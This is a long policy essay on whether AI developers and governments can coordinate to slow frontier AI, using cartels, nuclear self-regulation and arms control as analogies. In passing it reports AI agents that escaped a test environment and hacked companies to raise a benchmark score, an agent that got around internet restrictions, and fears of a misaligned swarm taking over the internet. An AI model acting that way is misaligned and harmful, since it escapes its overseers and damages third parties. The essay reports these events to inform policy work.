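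Cartels also got better with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better controls. Their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. The parties to AI talks could also learn from failed attempts if they had decades to keep trying.

In one respect, cartels make cooperation look easier than it would be for AI developers. A company that fixes prices sees the benefit in its accounts within months. A developer that slows down gives up measurable revenue in return for a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened.

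### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Safety agreements have the same weakness, because their main benefit is the absence of accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities feared that one more accident could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although membership is voluntary. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

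INPO grades each plant from one to four but does not publish the grades. Insurers use its standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has also twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Camacho writes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO began its work. We can't tell how much of this is due to INPO, because a government regulator also oversaw the utilities throughout. But research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, so the safer plants also earned more.

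The utilities had advantages that AI developers lack. They served separate regions and rarely competed for customers. They also ran nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would hurt its owner. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete against it.

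Newcomers now pose a challenge to INPO, much as they did to cartels. Of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others told Camacho they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit. They have never seen INPO's methods save them money, and some see INPO as more red tape.

Self-regulation in the American chemical industry began with a similar fear. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its trade association, which had about 180 members, launched a programme called Responsible Care.

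Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of emissions. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox compared participants with other chemical companies to test whether embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice could replace penalties. They concluded that opportunism can overcome these pressures and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Such comparisons are difficult because companies chose whether to join. A later analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 tried to correct for this, and estimated that plants belonging to participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted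 pollution by 15.9% on average relative to comparable plants of other companies.

Membership may have made things worse by acting as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If every member looks responsible, outsiders can't tell which ones to put pressure on. The programme has changed since. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo third-party audits.

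The nuclear industry's safety programme, INPO, looks much stronger than the chemical industry's, Responsible Care. INPO had inspectors and a regulator behind it, while Responsible Care relied on companies to report on themselves. Both industries feared that one company's accident would damage all of them, so that fear cannot explain the difference.

### Why inspection is hard between governments

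Governments have a further problem, because a foreign inspector may also be a spy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because any that are thorough enough to prove compliance can also show the other side how to attack. They object to the usual explanation that arms races come from the fear of secret cheating, since a state could remove this fear by opening its bases to inspectors, which costs very little compared with weapons or war.

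In their model, state A wants to stop state B from secretly arming. An agreement can work only if A is likely enough to catch B cheating, but doesn't learn so much that it would rather use the information against B than keep the agreement.

Suppose the two states share a benefit that is again worth 1 in every round and 10 in total. War now would leave A with 5 and B with 3. B can spend 0.1 in a round on a secret weapons project that has a 20% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, B can demand 8. An agreement worth 5 to each side will hold if A would catch an unfinished project at least 31% of the time. If the project's chance of success is 25%, A needs to catch it at least 43% of the time. A weapon that B can build faster therefore requires closer monitoring.

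If A can't monitor B well enough with spies and satellites, B has to let inspectors in. But if what the inspectors see raises the value to A of attacking from 5 to more than about 6.1, no division of the benefit will keep both sides in the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had given up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

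An AI company or government may likewise refuse inspections to protect model weights or military plans, even if it has kept every promise.

### Battleships and aircraft

Some weapons are so easy to see that inspectors are unnecessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the large warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow its progress. A country could exceed the tonnage limit slightly without anyone noticing, but the British Admiralty was sure it would hear of any violation that mattered.

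The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers, so checking would have required inspectors inside civilian industry. Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would no longer believe that Britain could defend it. Like the weak state in the earlier example, Britain had reason to refuse inspection even without any plan to cheat.

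The naval limits held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, while other kinds of arming continued. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, which gave the other navies two years' warning before the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Political change in Japan did more to end the treaty than secret cheating did.

Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are visible by satellite. What their chips are being used for is harder to see, just as it is hard to tell from outside whether an aircraft factory is making civilian or military planes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. A limit on new data centres might need no inspectors, but it would leave developers free to race on the chips they already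 have.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors either, although these weapons are much harder to see than battleships. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

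The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as laboratories that make biological weapons, so satellite images were little help in detecting the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

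The violation therefore went on for at least fourteen years before outsiders understood its scale. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, cheating was deterred only if it was detected within about half that time. The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty when the truth came out. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and didn't want them back, so it had no reason to respond by resuming an arms race.

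Governments later negotiated over adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets and still miss a determined cheat. If that was right, the ban could meet neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

### Missiles, from satellites to the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success limiting large missiles. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without its permission.

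Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were smaller and moved on trucks. In the first talks about them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

Before signing the INF Treaty in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union settled on a narrower arrangement in which inspectors would monitor a single missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor is the closest historical precedent for a chip that reports one agreed fact about a training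 run. However, it took years to negotiate, and it only had to check objects several metres long.

The change on the Soviet side came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as that caused by a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If so, the chance to agree may come suddenly and pass quickly, so a government would need to work out the inspections in advance.

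The last treaty in this series was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty didn't cover, including short-range nuclear weapons and several new Russian designs.

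Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its part in New START's transparency measures a year later, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. By then the INF Treaty and two other agreements on European security had collapsed, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

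Punishing a violation was often harder than detecting it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that this is typical because the United States values negotiations so highly that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after the other side has stopped. Tolerating violations doesn't always end cooperation. American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s mostly ignored or matched breaches of their agreement and went on colluding, but those breaches were small price cuts that the others could match within days.

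### The cases side by side

| Case | Parties | What others could observe | How fast a cheater gained | Punishment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing cartels | Mostly ten firms or fewer in US cases | Sales, if members shared figures | At once | Compensation, lost quota or a price war | About half ended within five years; some lasted decades |
| INPO | All US nuclear utilities | Nearly everything inside a plant | Slowly, through lower costs | Dearer insurance, or a report to the regulator | Still running after more than 45 years; many newcomers outside |
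| Responsible Care | About 180 firms | Each company's own report | At once, through a better reputation | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Members cut pollution no more than others, and perhaps less |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 states | Ships under construction | Over several years | Rivals build too | Held for about 14 years, then Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | More than 180 states today | Very little | Over several years, in secret | A complaint that the Soviet Union could veto | Still in force; the Soviet Union cheated for well over a decade |
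| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms limits | 2 states | Silos and submarines by satellite; later, warheads by inspection | Months to years | Rivals build too, or withdraw | A series of agreements from 1972 to 2026, with gaps |

The agreements that worked best had few parties or an organisation with real access, and in each, cheating was either visible or slow to benefit the cheater. The number of parties explains little by itself, because for most of the Cold War the only two powers that mattered greatly for biological weapons were the same two that limited their missiles.

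An AI agreement would have few parties, like the missile treaties. Verification would probably be its weakest point, because much of the progress in AI comes from research that satellites can't detect.

### How far the comparison goes

The agreements that historians can study in detail are mostly those that governments thought worth signing. Coe and Vaynman partly offset this bias by including failed negotiations. They point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending inspections could have prevented. In several cases, the two sides had other reasons to keep arming.

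Some agreements also required little of their parties. The United States had renounced biological weapons before it signed the convention. SALT I limited missile launchers but let both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising for years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, argues that governments have pursued advantage through these treaties as well as stability and disarmament, and finds a mixture of these motives in the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A treaty may therefore last only because it leaves the parties free to do what they most want. A limit on the size of training runs could similarly do little to restrain developers if they moved their effort into better algorithms.

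No agreement in the table limited a technology that helps to improve itself. A secret AI model could do research on its successor, whereas a secret battleship did nothing to speed up the design of the next one, so the gain from breaching an AI agreement might grow with each month the breach went undetected. The years of warning that protected the Washington treaty might shrink to months for an AI agreement.

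In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is possible however tempting it is to cheat, provided that monitoring can be made good enough and reveals nothing else of military value. The honest side is then never worse off than it would have been in an open race. For AI, the second condition may be harder to meet, since an inspector who can see everything about a training run can also copy it.

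## What AI developers have done so far

Between February and December 2026, the leading AI developers paused training, offered to pause if others did, endorsed one another's calls for caution and signed an accord at the White House. These steps give rivals very different reasons to hold back, though news reports often describe them all as a slowdown. A company that pauses after an incident is repairing its own systems, and might do the same if it had no competitors. A company that offers to pause if its rivals do gives up nothing until they accept. Under a joint agreement, each company has obligations to the others and can lose by breaking its word. A company can also try to start cooperation without an agreement, by making a sacrifice that its rivals can see and match.

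### Promises that depended on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other leading developers followed with their own policies. All were voluntary, so each company could rewrite its own. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early example. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the company had set capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the older policy.

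A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore restrains Anthropic only when it has the least to lose by pausing. A developer far ahead might well be careful anyway, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. If every developer adopted such a rule, none would pause during a close race, even though Fudenberg and Koh found that close rivals are best placed to pace themselves together.

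OpenAI has an older promise that also depends on what a rival does. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, so no rival can rely on the promise.

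In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause development jointly, and Axios describes it as the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

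The offer has required no sacrifice so far, but it can still be useful. In a stag hunt, a believable offer gives the players some of the assurance they lack. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to race would make the same offer, so rivals learn nothing from it.

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, committed the companies to even less. It doesn't ask any of them to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it did not come purely from employees.

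### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had had less severe incidents of its own, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

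In September OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions during a training run. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses probably set the companies back, since a developer that stops training loses time to its rivals. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what stopped and for how long. There is also little evidence that one company paused because the other had. Both stopped some work in August, but each had its own incidents to deal with. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI was stopping its most advanced training.

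A company that expects an accident to bring lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation has reason to pause even without an agreement, as in the one-shot models. The summer's pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to the risk of harm to their own business, but much weaker evidence that they would pause over a danger that would remain if a rival kept going.

### The endorsements of 12 September

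In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why AI companies should improve their models more slowly. First, progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

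Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

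*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within an hour, writing "Dario is right". Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Katja Grace had asked whether these three and Amodei could simply talk it over and stop. All four agreed in public within nine hours, but no joint pause followed.

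They had not agreed on what slowing down meant. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Each company could then keep racing internally, where its rivals can't see what it has built. Nobody named a speed or a date either, so the companies could not break the agreement. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days later. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases don't show that anyone cheated, and they are weak evidence of how fast the companies were training their next models.

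A rival clearly matched only one promise, the one about evaluators. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes this as a sign of how far Amodei's concern went. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were probably a bid to capture the regulators.

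### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the results. The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards, according to the accord's text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

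This joint agreement covers audits but not the speed of development, so a developer could comply with every part of it and still train its next model as fast as possible. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirement. There is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. Signing also required little of the companies because they were already doing some of these things or had promised to, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

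The accord became somewhat easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and announced dates for carrying it out, which The Standard lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will keep models from getting into systems they shouldn't. By 31 January 2027, each is to put in place minimum standards for its controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

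Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but it will be harder to see whether the auditor finds anything and what happens then. The accord's oversight falls between that of the two industry programmes described earlier. It has outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but no equivalent of the insurers and the regulator behind INPO. The regular meetings may matter more than the first set of duties, because they give the companies a place to negotiate stricter terms.

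### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law and some steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by January. The delay therefore differs from the summer's pauses and doesn't depend on what rivals do.

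Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

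The delay also looks smaller when compared with the speed-up it is meant to counter. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed but stopped for six weeks would still get about 77% more done in a year than before. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old speed, it would get 15% more done.

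Anthropic's other new rule is aimed directly at the speed-up. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development most when development is fastest. If a generation of models takes 26 weeks and research stops entirely during the wait, 14 days make it 8% longer and 60 days make it 33% longer. If AI cuts a generation to four weeks, 14 days make it 50% longer and 60 days make it about three times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

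Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that no one is publicly known to be checking the 14 days. The one piece of indirect evidence is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where the company told investors it had chosen to delay a new model by "more than a month". Lying in a prospectus is illegal, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something.

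Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It began publishing its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive.

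OpenAI did not match the delay, but it complained that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its proposal doesn't solve that problem because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports, it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

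Anthropic's position is less clear than it was in June, when the company wanted the option of a verified joint pause. Amodei now describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, would not count against a pause that included them. But his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would count against any pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that all the relevant parties joined. A rival considering the June offer would also need to know this.

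| Step | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could check | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer of June | None until others accept | The offer itself | General support, no joint pause |
| OpenAI's summer and September pauses | Lost training time | Mostly OpenAI's own account | Anthropic stopped some work after its own incidents |
| Evaluators inside the company | Possible leaks and embarrassing findings | The evaluators' reports | OpenAI promised the same |
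| White House accord | Low at first | Whether each company meets the deadlines | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's delay of November | At least six weeks of pretraining | A line in the prospectus | OpenAI proposed thresholds but no delay |

Anthropic has held back at least two models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. If rivals never respond to such delays, the company that delays gives up some of its advantage without getting any restraint from them in return.

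### What evaluators inside a company can see

Of the steps developers have taken so far, outside evaluation comes closest to verification. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers.

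People with this access could probably find out whether a large training run had started, and they could interview the staff working on it. To enforce a speed limit, auditors would also have to tell when AI systems are being used to automate AI research, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes. That is difficult when safety research and capability research use the same tools. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it a better researcher.

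The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would cap the risk that a company may run, for example at an existential risk of less than 1% a month. This would be harder still to audit, because assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody has measured. Such a cap could also allow a lot of risk. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year, and five such companies would together run about 45% a year if their risks were independent.

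Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could say. thezvi writes that the laboratories have still not provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

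METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's first long review and reported on 5 November, according to Tech Trenches, which adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rivals who read the report learned that Anthropic was speeding up, which the company might have preferred to keep quiet. But an event in the first week of the review could have taken twelve weeks to reach the public. Long delays in detection make secret racing more tempting, so a pacing agreement would need evaluators to raise an alarm within days.

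Outside evaluation would also need someone to act on the evaluator's warnings. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but Karpf objects that banks listen to those supervisors because a government can punish banks that don't. METR can do little to Anthropic beyond embarrassing it. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be chosen again some reason to soften their criticism.

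Under an agreement between developers, the evaluators could also report to the other members. An evaluator could tell each developer only whether the others were complying and keep the details private, as the Swiss firm did with European cartel members' sales figures. METR already has some practice at protecting confidential information, since it keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

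### What competition law allows

Any agreement to slow down must also comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Violators can go to prison, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the damage.

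A joint pause could fall under either heading, because it limits what companies develop and sell, but for the sake of safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the pause Anthropic suggested in June. A good motive offers only limited protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

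Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and registered joint research ventures can get more lenient treatment. Neither exception was written for an agreement to hold back research. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety. Even without a new law, it adds, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Anthropic has asked regulators for such guidance. Legal uncertainty can itself discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers may advise against talks that a court would have allowed.

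The law allows many other steps. A company can slow down alone, publish its safety methods and give evaluators access, and rivals can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Altman was therefore right that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei was also right that some forms of coordination need government support. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of its scheme, which differ in the legal problems they raise. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, which raises few problems if each decides alone. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause, and in the third, they agree to pause if any member's model fails a shared auditor's tests. Both are agreements between competitors. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause, so they don't need an agreement.

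The president's signature on the White House accord doesn't remove the companies' legal risk. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute them for attending meetings that he asked them to hold, but a customer or a state could still sue if those meetings produce a limit on development.

### Shareholders and newcomers

Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is poor evidence that investors won't punish caution. The company had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

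A better test would come if a rival released a much stronger model while Anthropic was waiting. Six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company whose current products are selling well. A longer delay would show up in its quarterly results, which shareholders could compare with those of developers that hadn't waited. But a public company also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors about its plans, so its filings help cooperation by giving rivals some information they can trust.

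Even if every company that signed the accord slowed down, others could use the time to catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a complete six-week stop would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He accepts that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Open-weight models also help everyone else catch up, and newcomers could undo a pacing agreement, as newcomers have undone many cartels.

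### Would pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Controlling newcomers would also benefit the companies already at the frontier, and critics suspect this is the real purpose. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

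The usual answer is that the rules Anthropic supports apply only to the largest developers. California's SB 53, which requires them to publish their safety procedures, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei argues that tougher tests for frontier models favour smaller challengers because the tests slow only the leading companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens in private, while the debate over AI is public.

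This answers the claim that the rules would crush small companies, but not the whole charge. A challenger is exempt until it gets close to the frontier, which is when it would start to threaten the companies already there. From then on it would need evaluators, audits and a waiting period of two or three months, all of which are easier to manage for a company that has raised $81 billion. Critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. A draft bill it had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. The company said within days that it would revise that part, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further than a federal law.

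The exemption also makes pacing harder, because a well-funded start-up can train a very powerful model before it earns $500 million a year, and a rule based on revenue would leave it free to race. A rule based on the model's computing power or capability would catch it, but would also expose more challengers to the costs that critics complain about. Anthropic can't prove its motives either way, but rivals and regulators can check whether a proposed rule would set Anthropic back more than the companies behind it. A waiting period meets this test fairly well, because the developer with the best new model loses the most by leaving it unused.

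## What the United States and China have done so far

American developers can't bind Chinese ones to a pacing agreement, so Amodei's plan ends with a request that governments negotiate. Between September and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. By the American account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI.

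### A dialogue and a warning channel

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue just before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. The White House summarized that meeting in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the part on AI. According to that part, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's.

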